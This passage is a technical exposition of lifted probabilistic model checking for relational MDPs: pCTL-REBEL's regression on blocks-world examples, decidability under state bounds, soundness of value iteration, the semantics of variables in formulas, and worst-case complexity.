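| 7 | 0.9 | move(X,Y,Z) | as in rule 3 | 1d + 2e | deleted |
| 8 | 0.1 | move(a,Y,b) | cl(a), cl(Y), on(a,b) | 1e + 2a | kept |
| 9 | 0.1 | move(X,a,Z) | as in rule 1 | 1e + 2b | deleted |
| 10 | 0.1 | move(X,Y,a) | as in rule 2 | 1e + 2c | deleted |
| 11 | 0.1 | move(X,Y,Z) | as in rule 3 | 1e + 2d | deleted |
| 12 | 0.0 | move(X,Y,Z) | cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z) | 1e + 2e | kept |

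The values of the deleted rules are too low. For example, rule 5 covers a move that leaves a on b whether it succeeds or fails, so its true value is 1.0. But the rule combines 1b with 2e, which comes from the catch-all and gives the failed outcome a value of 0. The algorithm cannot avoid making such pairs because the catch-all also matches goal states.

The incorrect rules do no harm because the list is sorted from highest value to lowest. Every rule that matches a state gives the state's true value or a lower one, and the first match gives the true value. The sum of two such values is therefore never too high, and pairing the two first matches gives the correct sum. This means the correct rule is always in the list, ahead of any incorrect rule for the same state and action.

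After deleting the six redundant rules and removing the actions, the algorithm is left with

- 1.0 ← cl(X), cl(a), on(X,Z), on(a,b)
- 1.0 ← cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,a), on(a,b)
- 1.0 ← cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z), on(a,b)
- 0.9 ← cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z)
- 0.1 ← cl(a), cl(Y), on(a,b)
- 0.0 ← cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z)

Removing the actions discards the best first move for each description. Anyone who wants the policy as well as the probability would have to keep the actions.

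The fifth line gives a probability of only 0.1, even though a is already on b, because the formula requires a to be on b *after* one step and the model has no action for waiting. The line applies, for example, when there are three blocks, with a on b and c alone on the floor. The arm cannot lift b, which is covered, or c, which is on the floor. It can only move a from b to c, so a stays on b only if the move fails, which happens with probability 0.1.

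If c is on a fourth block d, the arm can move c onto a, which leaves a on b whether or not the move succeeds. The first line matches this state and gives it the value 1.0. The fifth line also matches, since a and c are both clear, but it has no effect because it comes later in the list.

A state in which all the blocks form a single tower matches none of the six lines. Only one block is clear, and no move is possible. Yang and colleagues explain elsewhere that the rule 0.0 ← ∅ ensures that every state gets a value, but their example ends with a narrower rule. Putting 0.0 ← ∅ back at the end gives the tower the value 0, which is correct because it has no next state.

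### Stopping at the goal and restricting the way there

If the question is instead whether a gets onto b *within* one step, a state with a on b has already reached the goal. The algorithm then puts the rule 1.0 ← on(a,b) at the top of the sorted list. This rule subsumes every rule in the table that mentions on(a,b), so of the twelve only rules 4 and 12 survive:

- 1.0 ← on(a,b)
- 0.9 ← cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z)
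- 0.0 ← cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z)

With a threshold of 0.9, the first two lines are the answer worked out by hand in the background section. The arrangement with c alone on the floor had the value 0.1 under "next" and now has the value 1.

A condition on the way to the goal enters through S1. The second example that Yang and colleagues work through is

$$[on(c,d)\; U^{\le 1}\, on(a,b)],$$

where c must be on d until a is on b. Regress now has to combine {cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z)} with {on(c,d)}. The block under a may be c or some other block, so two descriptions take the place of one:

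- 0.9 ← cl(a), cl(b), on(a,c), on(c,d)
- 0.9 ← cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z), on(c,d)

The extra condition also splits the other cases. Each outcome yields 15 partial rules instead of 5, and these combine into 35 rules instead of 12. The final list still has only six rules: 1.0 ← on(a,b), the two above, and three with the value 0.0. The top rule does not mention c or d because an "until" formula is true immediately if its goal already holds.

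The catch-all is needed here as well. If a and b are clear, a is on e, and c is not on d, the arm can put a on b in one move, but the formula does not allow starting from this state. The state's value should therefore be 0, and none of the six lines matches it.

### Three rounds: which states reach the goal within three steps

For a property with a step limit of k, the algorithm runs k rounds and then compares the values in the list with the threshold. (Without a limit, it repeats the rounds until neither the descriptions nor the values change appreciably.) Consider

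$$P_{\ge 0.9}[F^{\le 3}\, on(a,b)].$$

The first round gives the three-line list above. In the second round, the algorithm regresses from the description with the value 0.9, {cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z)}. Some single move must lead to a state in which both blocks are clear and a is on another block. Apart from states that already match one of the first two lines, there are three possibilities:

- {cl(X), cl(Y), cl(b), on(X,a), on(a,Z)}: a block X sits on a and can go onto Y.
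- {cl(b), cl(Y), on(b,a), on(a,Z)}: b itself sits on a and can go onto Y.
- {cl(X), cl(Y), cl(a), on(X,b), on(a,Z)}: a block X sits on b and can go onto Y.

All three need two successful moves in two steps, so their value is 0.81. The start state in the background section's four-block example, where the goal was on(a,c), has the same value.

In the same round, the value of {cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z)} rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, because moving a onto b either reaches the goal or leaves another attempt. The algorithm also considers moving a onto some third block W. Whether or not this move succeeds, a and b are still clear and one step is left, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The description for this move needs the extra condition cl(W), so the more general description with the higher value subsumes it and the algorithm deletes it. This deletion implements the maximum over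 actions, because the better move comes first in the list and makes the worse one redundant.

The third round repeats the procedure, and the value of a state with one block in the way rises to 0.972, again matching the four-block example.

States with two blocks in the way get their first positive value in this round. One description of these states is {cl(X), cl(Y), cl(b), on(X,W), on(W,a), on(a,Z)}, where X can move onto Y, then W onto X, and finally a onto b. All three moves have to succeed, so the probability is 0.9³ = 0.729.

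| Successful moves needed | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a is on b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (nothing in the way) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 2 (one block in the way) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.972 |
| 3 (two blocks in the way) | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the states in the first three rows pass and those in the last row fail. The answer consists of five descriptions: {on(a,b)}, {cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z)} and the three with one block in the way. Together, the five cover every satisfying arrangement for any number of blocks.

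The number of blocks in the way is only a shorthand, because each of them also needs a clear block to move onto. The four-block example starts with c on a, a on d, and b alone on the floor. Only c is in the way of putting a on b, but c can only move onto b. After that, the arm can put c back on a or put a on c, and neither move leads to a state where b is clear and a is free to move onto it. The probability of getting a onto b is therefore 0, and none of the five descriptions matches the starting state, since they require another clear block Y.

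If a sits on X and X sits on b, the arm must first lift a off X, then move X off b, and then put a on b. This takes three successful moves, although X is the only other block involved, so the state belongs in the last row. If a stands directly on the floor, the arm can never lift it, and the value is 0 after any number of rounds.

### Reading off an "at most" answer

To answer a formula with a threshold, Yang and colleagues' published procedure goes through the final list and returns the description in each rule whose value meets the bound. This is correct for "at least" bounds because the rules that pass are at the top of the list. If a state matches one of them, the first rule it matches also passes.

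For "at most" bounds, returning the descriptions alone gives a wrong answer. Take

$$P_{\le 0.5}[F^{\le 1}\, on(a,b)].$$

In the three-line list for one step, only the last rule has a value of at most 0.5, so the procedure returns {cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z)}. This description also matches the state {cl(a), cl(b), on(a,c)}, with X = a, Y = b and Z = c. But from that state the arm can put a on b with probability 0.9, which violates the bound. The list is correct, because an earlier rule gives this state 0.9. The error arises when the procedure takes a description out of the list without excluding the states that earlier rules match.

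Keeping the descriptions in order solves the problem for a single state. The state satisfies an "at most p" formula if the first description that matches it has a value of at most p, or equivalently if no description with a value above p matches it. When such a formula is part of a larger one, the checker would have to pass these exclusions to the outer computation, which would otherwise start from too many goal states. This matters particularly for safety requirements, which usually take the "at most" form.

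### Nested formulas

A formula can contain other formulas with their own probability bounds. The algorithm arranges the formula's parts in a parse tree, where each leaf is a fact or another abstract state and each inner node is an operator. It then works from the leaves to the root, replacing each part with the set of abstract states that satisfy it.

The main procedure, Check, treats the operators as follows:

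- For a fact, it returns the description that consists of this fact. For a negated fact, it returns the negated fact.
- For φ₁ ∧ φ₂, it checks both parts and returns the most general common specialisations of every pair of results.
- For φ₁ ∨ φ₂, it checks both parts and returns all the results together.
- For a "next" formula, it checks the part after X, runs one round and applies the threshold.
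- For an "until" formula, it checks both parts, uses the first set as the condition S1 and the second as the goal S2, runs the required number of rounds and applies the threshold.

The nested formula from the background section, in which a has to get onto b within four steps, has a parse tree with four inner nodes. The algorithm evaluates them in this order:

| Node | Formula | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
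| φ₁ | P≥0.9 [X cl(e)] | 1 |
| φ₂ | P≥0.8 [φ₁ U≤2 on(c,d)] | 2 |
| φ₃ | on(a,b) ∧ φ₂ | none |
| φ₄ | P≥0.5 [cl(a) U≤4 φ₃] | 4 |

For φ₁, the algorithm has to find the states in which the arm can make e clear, or keep it clear, with probability at least 0.9 in one move. Working through the cases gives three descriptions:

- {cl(e), cl(Y), on(e,Z)}: e is clear and the arm can move e itself, so e stays clear either way.
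- {cl(e), cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z)}: e is clear and the arm can move another block without covering e.
- {cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,e)}: a block sits on e, and the arm can remove it with probability 0.9.

These three descriptions become the condition S1 for φ₂, whose goal is on(c,d). One move before the goal, c and d must be clear and c must be on some other block. Combining this with the three descriptions, and deleting those that a more general one subsumes, leaves four cases:

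- {cl(c), cl(d), cl(e), on(c,Z)}: e is clear.
- {cl(c), cl(d), on(c,e)}: c sits on e.
- {cl(c), cl(d), on(c,Z), on(d,e)}: d sits on e.
- {cl(c), cl(d), cl(X), on(c,Z), on(X,e)}: another clear block sits on e.

In the third case, the two formulas rely on different moves. To satisfy φ₁, the arm would have to take d off e, while φ₂ requires it to put c on d, which keeps e covered. The state still passes because φ₁ only requires that a suitable move exists, and the algorithm has already replaced φ₁ by a set of states before it starts on φ₂. After two rounds, these four descriptions have a value of 0.99. A second backward step adds states that need two successful moves and have a value of 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.8.

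The conjunction φ₃ needs no further rounds, but it can multiply the cases. Combining {on(a,b)} with {cl(c), cl(d), cl(e), on(c,Z)} gives two descriptions, because Z may be a or a block that is neither a nor b:

- {on(a,b), cl(c), cl(d), cl(e), on(c,a)}
- {on(a,b), cl(c), cl(d), cl(e), on(c,Z)}

All the descriptions for φ₃ form the goal of φ₄, so the initial list for φ₄ gives each of them the value 1.0 and ends with 0.0 ← ∅. In the next four rounds, Regress adds cl(a) to every state before the goal state, but not to the goal state itself. The first of the two descriptions above, with c on top of a, is therefore an acceptable end point, as long as a was clear until the last move put c there.

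In this formula, the thresholds for φ₂ and φ₄ do not exclude any state from which the arm can reach the goal in the permitted number of moves while respecting the conditions along the way. Even if φ₄ requires four moves and all of them must succeed, the probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is more than 0.5. An outer threshold of 0.7 would exclude states that need four moves, and the algorithm would return fewer descriptions after the same seven rounds.

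## What has been proved about correctness and infinitely many objects

pCTL-REBEL can run on a world with infinitely many blocks, since its lists never enumerate them. Whether it finishes, and whether its answer is then correct, depends on the property and on how many objects a single state can contain.

With finitely many objects the problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always ends with the right answer. Yang and colleagues argue that there are finitely many ground states, so an algorithm can go through them all. For a property with a step limit of k, k rounds of value iteration give the exact maximum. Without a limit, value iteration may approach the maximum forever without reaching it. However, at least one optimal policy never randomises and depends only on the current state, and there are finitely many such policies. An algorithm can therefore find the exact maximum by solving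 a set of linear equations for each policy's probabilities of reaching the goal and taking the largest value, though this is far too slow to be practical.

### A computer built from objects

With infinitely many objects, a state can act as unlimited memory. A few relational rules can then imitate a counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered program and two counters that hold whole numbers. Its instructions can add one to a counter, or subtract one if the counter is above zero and otherwise jump to another line. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

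To build the machine, represent each counter by a stack of objects on a named base, z1 or z2. The height of the stack above the base is the number in the counter. The fact at(l) records the current program line, top1(X) marks the top of the first stack, and free(Y) marks an unused object. These rules, each with probability 1, handle the first counter:

| Instruction on line l | Facts before | Facts after |
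|---|---|---|
| Add one, go to line m | at(l), top1(X), free(Y) | at(m), top1(Y), on(Y,X) |
| Above zero: subtract one, go to line m | at(l), top1(Y), on(Y,X) | at(m), top1(X), free(Y) |
| At zero: go to line j | at(l), top1(z1) | at(j), top1(z1) |

The second counter has matching rules. In the starting state both stacks are empty, the machine is on line 1, and infinitely many objects are free. This state satisfies

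$$P_{\ge 1}[F\; at(halt)]$$

exactly when the machine halts. A checker that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

The same construction shows that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite worlds, whether a bad event is impossible in all members of the family, however large. Suppose the starting state has n free objects instead of infinitely many. The question is decidable for each n. A machine that halts needs only finitely many objects, so it reaches the halt line for some n, while a machine that runs forever never reaches it for any n. An algorithm that could decide the question for whole families would therefore solve the halting problem. Lifting can still cover whole families in particular cases.

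The problem is undecidable because one state can contain an unlimited number of objects and the horizon is also unlimited. Yang and colleagues connect the undecidability with infinite branching, since an arm could put a clear block on any of infinitely many others. In the counter machine, however, all free objects are interchangeable, so the choice among them does not affect the computation. With a step limit, the machine can execute only a limited number of instructions, and each backward round of pCTL-REBEL turns one finite list into another. The alternative is to keep the unlimited horizon and limit the number of objects in each state.

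### A limit on each state instead of on the world

The second approach comes from research on business software. In *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013) studied systems in which people and programs work on a shared database of orders, invoices and payments. The database can draw on infinitely many values, and checking is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if no state in any run contains more than a fixed number of distinct values and the system is uniform, which roughly means that it treats all values alike except those it names. A finite model then satisfies the same properties. The article combines results they had published in 2011 and 2012, which Yang and colleagues extended to probabilistic systems.

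Limiting the number of objects in each state is a much weaker condition than limiting the number in a whole run. A help desk may never have more than fifty open tickets and still see an endless stream of new customers. Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012) separated these two conditions in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*. In their systems, actions can call an outside service for a value, which may be new. They proved that, without restrictions, it is undecidable whether even a simple statement without variables always holds. If states are bounded, a finite model is enough for a rich logic, although infinitely many values may appear in a single run. Their construction reuses names. After a customer's ticket has closed, the next new customer in the model can take the old name.

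Recycling names would give wrong answers for a formula that tracks a customer who has left, because the name may now refer to someone else. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues therefore let their formulas follow an object only while it stays in the database. Belardinelli and colleagues use a logic without this restriction.

Bagheri Hariri and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of their kind, whether it is bounded. They offer a test that can confirm boundedness but can't refute it. The test looks for a loop in the rules that keeps generating new values and feeds them into another loop that keeps copying values from state to state. If there is no such pair, the system is bounded. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) shows that verification can check whether a theory of actions maintains boundedness. The two results are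 compatible if the second assumes a given bound. To find out whether a system exceeds 50 objects, one can build a finite model with room for 50 objects plus those that a single action can add, and look for a step that takes the total above 50. To find out whether any limit exists, one would have to repeat this for 51, 52 and so on, perhaps without end. De Giacomo and colleagues also argue that bounded theories are common in practice, because facts lapse or because an agent forgets old facts as it learns new ones.

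### Theorem 1: a finite model with the same answers

The central theorem of Yang and colleagues applies the state bound to relational MDPs. Its finite model arises in three steps:

1. Fix a bound b. Keep the ground states that mention at most b objects, and the transitions between them. This is the bounded model, M_b. It may still have infinitely many states, because the objects can have infinitely many names.
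2. Collect the set C of objects that the formula or the rules mention by name.
3. In every state, replace all other objects by variables, and merge states that become the same up to the choice of variables. This is the abstract model, M_φ.

M_φ is finite because there are finitely many relations and at most b objects to fill them. With cl, on and three objects, for example, there are three possible facts of the form cl(X) and six of the form on(X,Y) with X and Y different, so at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Theorem 1 then states that

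$$M_b \models \phi \iff M_\phi \models \phi.$$

The proof rests on the earlier argument about renaming blocks. Two ground states are indistinguishable if a one-to-one renaming of objects turns one into the other and leaves every object in C alone. Suppose that the formula names only a. Then these two states are indistinguishable, by the renaming that sends b to d and c to e:

- s₁ = {cl(a), cl(b), on(a,c)}
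- s₂ = {cl(a), cl(d), on(a,e)}

Indistinguishable states can fire the same rules (Proposition 1). For example, the move rule applies to s₁ as move(a,b,c), and the renaming turns this into move(a,d,e), which applies to s₂. The argument works for any rule because the renaming does not change any object that a rule mentions by name.

By Proposition 2, matching actions lead to matching results with equal probabilities. With probability 0.9, the first move leads to {cl(a), cl(c), on(a,b)} and the second to {cl(a), cl(e), on(a,d)}, which are again renamings of each other. With probability 0.1, both states stay unchanged.

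Together, the two propositions show that indistinguishability is a probabilistic bisimulation. Any behaviour possible from one state, now or later, can be matched from the other with the same probability. All states in one class therefore have the same value in every round. This also holds for nested formulas, which one can evaluate from the inside out. Yang and colleagues assume that their infinite MDPs have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The finite model justifies this assumption, because one can take an optimal policy for the finite model and rename its actions to fit each ground state.

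This argument works only if the published definitions are adjusted. The definition of bisimulation compares the same ground action in both states, but move(a,b,c) is impossible in s₂. Proposition 2 correctly compares the renamed actions. The definition of M_φ also admits partial descriptions such as {cl(a)}, which covers both s₁ and a state in which a stands on the floor and can never move. No single description can behave like both, so the states of the finite model have to be complete patterns. The algorithm may still use partial descriptions, because regression adds whatever conditions an action requires. Finally, M_φ has b variables minus one for each object named in the formula. If b is 2 and the formula names a, M_φ has only one variable, but describing a state in which c sits on d takes two. Allowing b variables fixes this and keeps the model finite.

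### What the bound leaves out

The theorem compares M_φ with M_b, and M_b is not always the original system. Yang and colleagues illustrate the bound with a table that holds at most b blocks, to which an agent can bring new blocks. Suppose that the table holds three parts and b is 3. An arm tries to replace an old part by a new one. With probability 0.8 it succeeds, and three parts are on the table. With probability 0.2 it puts the new part down without removing the old one, and the table jams with four parts on it. The requirement is

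$$P_{\le 0.1}[F^{\le 1}\, jam].$$

In the original system the probability of a jam is 0.2, so the requirement fails. M_b has no state with four parts, so by definition it omits the transition to the jam. The probability of a jam is then 0, and the requirement holds. It also holds in M_φ, as Theorem 1 implies, because both models lack the jam.

The remaining outcome still has probability 0.8, so the action's probabilities no longer sum to 1 and M_b is not strictly an MDP. If the missing 0.2 counts as failure to reach the goal, every course of events in M_b is also possible in the original with the same probability. A simple "at least" claim that holds in M_b then also holds in the original, but an "at most" claim may not. Scaling the 0.8 up to 1 would be worse, because the arm would seem to succeed every time and even "at least" claims that hold in M_b could be false in the original.

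The rules that Yang and colleagues allow avoid this problem, because an outcome may not introduce new variables, so an action can add an object only by name. The table in their illustration would need a more general kind of rule. If the initial state has n objects, no later state can mention more than n plus the number of named objects, so a bound b at least this large excludes no reachable state. The algorithm also discards descriptions with more than b terms, but these could not match any state within the bound.

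This also limits what "infinitely many objects" means. In the blocks world, moving a block never changes which blocks exist, so the theorem with b = 15 covers all blocks worlds with up to 15 blocks, whatever their names, but not a world with 16. Covering worlds of every size requires a limited horizon or a goal that needs few objects. Where an action can bring in objects, someone has to show that the system stays within the bound, which is a property of the system rather than the checker.

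### When the computed probability is exact

Yang and colleagues call pCTL-REBEL sound for formulas with step limits, where its values are exact apart from rounding. Rounding can change the result when a value is at a threshold. Two drives that each succeed with probability 0.8 both succeed with probability 0.64, but double-precision arithmetic computes 0.8 × 0.8 as 0.6400000000000001. A program using this arithmetic would wrongly reject the claim that the probability is at most 0.64. Computing with fractions avoids the error, since 4/5 × 4/5 is exactly 16/25.

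Yang and colleagues say that the algorithm is not sound for properties without a step limit. It stops when the descriptions no longer change and no value has changed by more than a small number ε in the last round, but the values may still be far from their limit. (The paper's text describes this intended behaviour, but the loop condition in its pseudocode joins the two tests with "or", which would make a check without a step limit run forever.)

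Suppose that a robot can pull at a part that is stuck. Each pull breaks the part with probability 0.01, frees it with probability 0.01, and otherwise changes nothing. If the robot keeps pulling, breaking and freeing are equally likely in the end, so the maximum probability that part a eventually breaks is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and computes

$$V_{t+1} = 0.01 + 0.98\,V_t, \qquad V_t = 0.5\,(1 - 0.98^t).$$

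With ε = 0.001, it stops after 115 rounds at a value of about 0.451. A checker would then certify

$$P_{\le 0.46}[F\; broken(a)],$$

although the true probability is 0.5. The last change was just under 0.001, but the remaining error is about 0.049, 49 times as large.

A smaller ε helps in this example, but no fixed ε is safe for every system. If breaking and freeing each have probability one in ten million, and ε is one in a million, the values change so little that the procedure can stop after a round or two. It then reports a probability close to 0, although the true maximum is still 0.5.

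The values approach the maximum from below, so any error is an underestimate. If a value meets an "at least" threshold, the true maximum does too, and the certificate is valid. The procedure may still reject a true "at least" claim, as it would reject "at least 0.5" for the stuck part however many rounds it ran. For the "at most" bounds of safety requirements, a value that is too low can lead to false approval. Yang and colleagues report that the approximation is precise in practice, but this does not help with a system whose values change slowly.

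### Closing in from above

To know how far the values still have to rise, a checker needs an upper bound. Yang and colleagues cite Haddad and Monmege (2014), whose interval iteration provides one for ordinary MDPs. It adds a second sequence that starts too high and decreases. For the stuck part, this sequence starts at 1 and follows the same equation, which gives 0.5 (1 + 0.98ᵗ) after t rounds. After 228 rounds the two sequences are less than 0.01 apart, and the true value lies between them. The checker can answer some questions sooner. It can refute "at most 0.46" after 126 rounds, when the lower sequence passes 0.46, and confirm "at most 0.55" after 114.

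The upper sequence can get stuck above the true probability if the agent can cycle through the same states forever. In the four-block example of the previous section, c is on a, a is on d and b is alone on the floor. The arm can never put a on b, but it can keep moving c onto b and back again. If both states start with the value 1, each iteration computes an average of ones, so the upper bound stays at 1 although the true probability is 0. Interval iteration therefore first finds the sets of states in which the agent can stay forever and merges each into a single state, keeping only the actions that can leave the set. In this example there are no such actions, so the merged state gets the value 0.

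The published version of pCTL-REBEL has only the lower sequence. An upper sequence of abstract rules would be easy to start, with "1.0 ← ∅" in place of "0.0 ← ∅". It would be harder to find the circular sets among partial descriptions, which overlap and change in number from round to round. Theorem 1 offers a way around this, because under a state bound the complete patterns form an ordinary finite MDP, to which any repair for ground models applies. For ten blocks, two of them named in the property, this MDP has the 2,084 states counted earlier, which is small for a ground checker. Checking this MDP loses the extra saving from partial descriptions but gives reliable bounds for unlimited horizons.

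A checker can also verify an upper bound that somebody has proposed. Take a list of values that gives every goal state the value 1, and run one round on it. If no value rises, the list is an upper bound on the true maximum. The reason is that ordinary value iteration starts at or below these values, and a round applied to lower values never produces higher results, so it can never overtake them. For the stuck part, the list

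- 1.0 ← broken(a)
- 0.5 ← stuck(a)
- 0.0 ← ∅

passes the test. Pulling at a gives 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.5, and pulling at any other part leaves the value where it was. These three lines prove "at most 0.5" for an unlimited horizon and any number of parts, without a state bound. They are a certificate in lifted form, and one round of the existing algorithm, plus a comparison of two lists, would suffice to check it. Finding such a list is harder than checking it, and for some systems no finite list may be good enough.

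### Which object does a variable mean?

A proof about a formula is useful only if the formula says what its author meant. The formula ¬damaged(X) says only that some object is undamaged, and relational pCTL does not allow negation in front of anything larger than a single fact. To require that no object is ever damaged, one would naturally write

$$P_{\le 0.01}[F\; damaged(X)].$$

The formula's meaning depends on when one chooses X. If one chooses X first, the formula means that some object has a probability of at most 0.01 of being damaged. If one chooses X inside the probability operator, separately in each course of events, it means that the probability that at least one object gets damaged is at most 0.01.

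Yang and colleagues' article supports both readings. Their Example 5 uses the first reading, explaining a similar formula as "there exists a block A that can become clear" and choosing block b for A before considering the next state. The formal definition also starts by assigning objects to the variables, but it matches the second reading because its clause for the probability operator does not pass the assignment on to later states, where the variables can stand for other objects. The algorithm also follows the second reading, since it starts from the rule "1.0 ← damaged(X)", which gives the value 1 to every state in which at least one object is damaged.

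Consider 100 boxes, each of which the robot may move once, with a probability of 0.001 of damaging it.

| Statement | Probability to compare with 0.01 | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Some box has a low risk of damage | 0.001 for any one box | Yes |
| Every box has a low risk of damage | 0.001 for each box | Yes |
| There is a low risk that any box gets damaged | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095 | No |

The first statement is almost useless as a safety requirement, because a robot that smashed 99 boxes and could not reach the last one would satisfy it. The third is what "no object is ever damaged" should mean, so the choice should be made inside the operator. Neither reading gives the second statement, which would require a separate formula for each named box or an argument from symmetry that all boxes have the same risk.

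With the choice inside, the language can express more than its grammar suggests. The formula

$$P_{\le 0}[F^{\le 0}\, damaged(X)]$$

looks zero steps ahead and says that the probability of seeing a damaged object right now is 0, that is, that no object is damaged. This is the full negation that the grammar seems to rule out, and it can serve as a condition to maintain on the way to a goal. The published procedure for reading off "at most" answers would get it wrong, however. It returns the empty description, which matches every state, for the reason given in the previous section.

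Yang and colleagues name another limit themselves: a variable cannot connect two parts of a conjunction. In

$$fragile(X) \wedge P_{\ge 0.5}[F\; broken(X)]$$

the fragile box and the box that breaks may be different ones. Within a single list of facts the connection works, so "at some point a fragile box is broken" is expressible as reaching {fragile(X), broken(X)}, provided that a box stays fragile after it breaks. A requirement that follows one unnamed box through several stages, such as "every box that enters the depot eventually leaves it", is out of reach.

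### Agents that act on beliefs

All these results assume that the policy has access to the whole state. A robot with noisy sensors has to act on its beliefs instead, which changes which problems are decidable. Liu and Lakemeyer (2025), in *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification*, study robot programs whose tests refer to degrees of belief, as in "repeat until you are certain that you have reached the coffee". Checking these programs is undecidable even though their states consist of a fixed, finite set of quantities, such as the robot's position, with no growing collection of objects.

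The proof uses probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and move between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter they read. No algorithm can decide whether some word brings such an automaton into an accepting state with at least a given probability. A robot that chooses actions without seeing their results is like someone choosing the letters. It knows only a probability distribution over the states, called its belief, and even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. A state bound therefore does not make the problem decidable, because it limits the number of objects but not the number of possible beliefs.

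Liu and Lakemeyer looked for restrictions on actions that would make the problem decidable. It remains undecidable when an action's effects cannot depend on the current state but its probabilities can, and also when the probabilities are fixed but the effects can depend on the state in a limited way. They leave open the case in which neither depends on the state.

A step limit and a ban on nested probability operators together restore decidability for any description of the actions in Liu and Lakemeyer's framework. The starting conditions may still allow infinitely many worlds. Liu and Lakemeyer sort these worlds into finitely many groups, according to which of the relevant statements are true after each short sequence of actions. Each group yields a finite model that existing checkers can handle.

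In their example, the coffee is at position 2 and the robot believes it is at position 0, but the program's description says only that its position is 0 or less. A step east moves it one or two units with equal probability. Three groups of worlds are enough to determine whether the robot will be certain within two actions that it has reached the coffee: those where it starts at 0, at −1, or below −1. From 0, stepping east and then sensing succeeds with probability 0.5, and every other choice of two actions fails. No choice succeeds from the other starting points.

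Liu and Lakemeyer therefore judge the claim "with probability at least 0.5" to be false, because their semantics requires it to hold for every policy and every possible world. Under the convention of Yang and colleagues, which requires only one good policy, the same claim would be true for a robot that starts at 0.

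## How the cost grows in the worst case

Decidability guarantees only that a checker eventually stops. Its running time depends on the number of objects, the arity of the relations (how many objects one fact connects), the number of outcomes per action, the horizon, the nesting of the formula and the number of named objects. Adding objects mainly slows a ground checker, while adding outcomes, steps or nested operators slows the lifted algorithm more.

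### Polynomial time in an exponentially large model

For an ordinary finite MDP M and a pCTL formula Φ, Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives the checking time as

$$O(\text{poly}(\text{size}(M)) \cdot n_{\max} \cdot |\Phi|),$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the largest step limit in the formula and |Φ| is the number of its operators. Doubling the step limit at most doubles this bound, and a nested operator only adds another pass over the states.

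The problem is the size of M. With n objects, a relation of arity r has $n^r$ possible facts. Each can be true or false, so there are up to $2^{n^r}$ states. For ten objects and a single relation:

| Arity | Possible facts | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 100 | about 10³⁰ |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

An algorithm might avoid listing the states, but complexity theory limits how much this can help. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, reports results for MDPs whose states assign true or false to each proposition in a list. Deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with sufficient probability is EXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time in every case. If the policy may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is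 PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Most researchers believe that such problems also need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

Without chance, planning is PSPACE-complete even with an unlimited horizon. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) credits this result to Bylander but adds that many planners work well in practice. Nested pCTL formulas do not raise the complexity class, because p propositions give at most $2^p$ states, so Katoen's bound remains exponential.

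One might hope that relational MDPs are easier, because the rules stay the same and only the number of objects grows. But a fixed set of rules can imitate a computer with a tape. Let each cell of the tape be an object, and let next(X,Y) mean that cell Y follows cell X. The facts zero(X) and one(X) record what a cell contains, and q(X) means that the machine is in state q and reading cell X. An instruction to write 0, move right and enter state r then becomes a rule:

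- Before: q(X), one(X), next(X,Y).
- After, with probability 1: r(Y), zero(X), next(X,Y).

Other instructions can have the next state chosen by the agent or at random. If the property requires reaching an accepting state with probability 1, every random outcome must lead to acceptance. The machine is then an alternating machine, and alternating machines with a polynomial amount of tape can solve every problem in EXP. Checking this fixed set of rules is therefore EXP-complete in the number of objects, even though no rule needs more than two variables and no object has a name. The interchangeability of the objects does not make checking easier, because n cells can hold $2^n$ different contents and none of these tapes is a renaming of another.

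The worst case is even harder if the arity can grow as well. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (2024) analyses planning without chance in PDDL, the standard language for relational planning problems. If the arity is at most k, a shortest plan for m objects has at most $2^{m^k}$ steps. If the arity can grow with the problem, some problems with descriptions of length about j log j have shortest plans of $2^{2^{j-1}}$ steps, which is about 18 billion billion for j = 7.

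### How large the finite abstraction can be

Theorem 1 replaces a state-bounded MDP by a finite one, but finite can still mean enormous. With b terms, there are b possible facts of the form cl(X) and b² of the form on(X,Y), and hence at most $2^{b+b^2}$ descriptions. For b = 5, this is more than a billion, nearly all of them impossible:

| Descriptions with at most five terms | Number |
|---|---|
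| All sets of facts | 1,073,741,824 |
| Without facts such as on(X,X) | 33,554,432 |
| Only those that real blocks can satisfy | 2,512 |
| The same, up to renaming, if a and b have names | 468 |
| The same, up to renaming, if no block has a name | 36 |

The third row follows from two restrictions. The "on" facts must form towers, and only the top of a tower can be clear. A partial description can also leave open whether the top is clear, so k towers allow $2^k$ choices. Five blocks have 120, 240, 120, 20 and 1 arrangements with one to five towers, which gives

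$$120 \cdot 2 + 240 \cdot 4 + 120 \cdot 8 + 20 \cdot 16 + 1 \cdot 32 = 2512.$$

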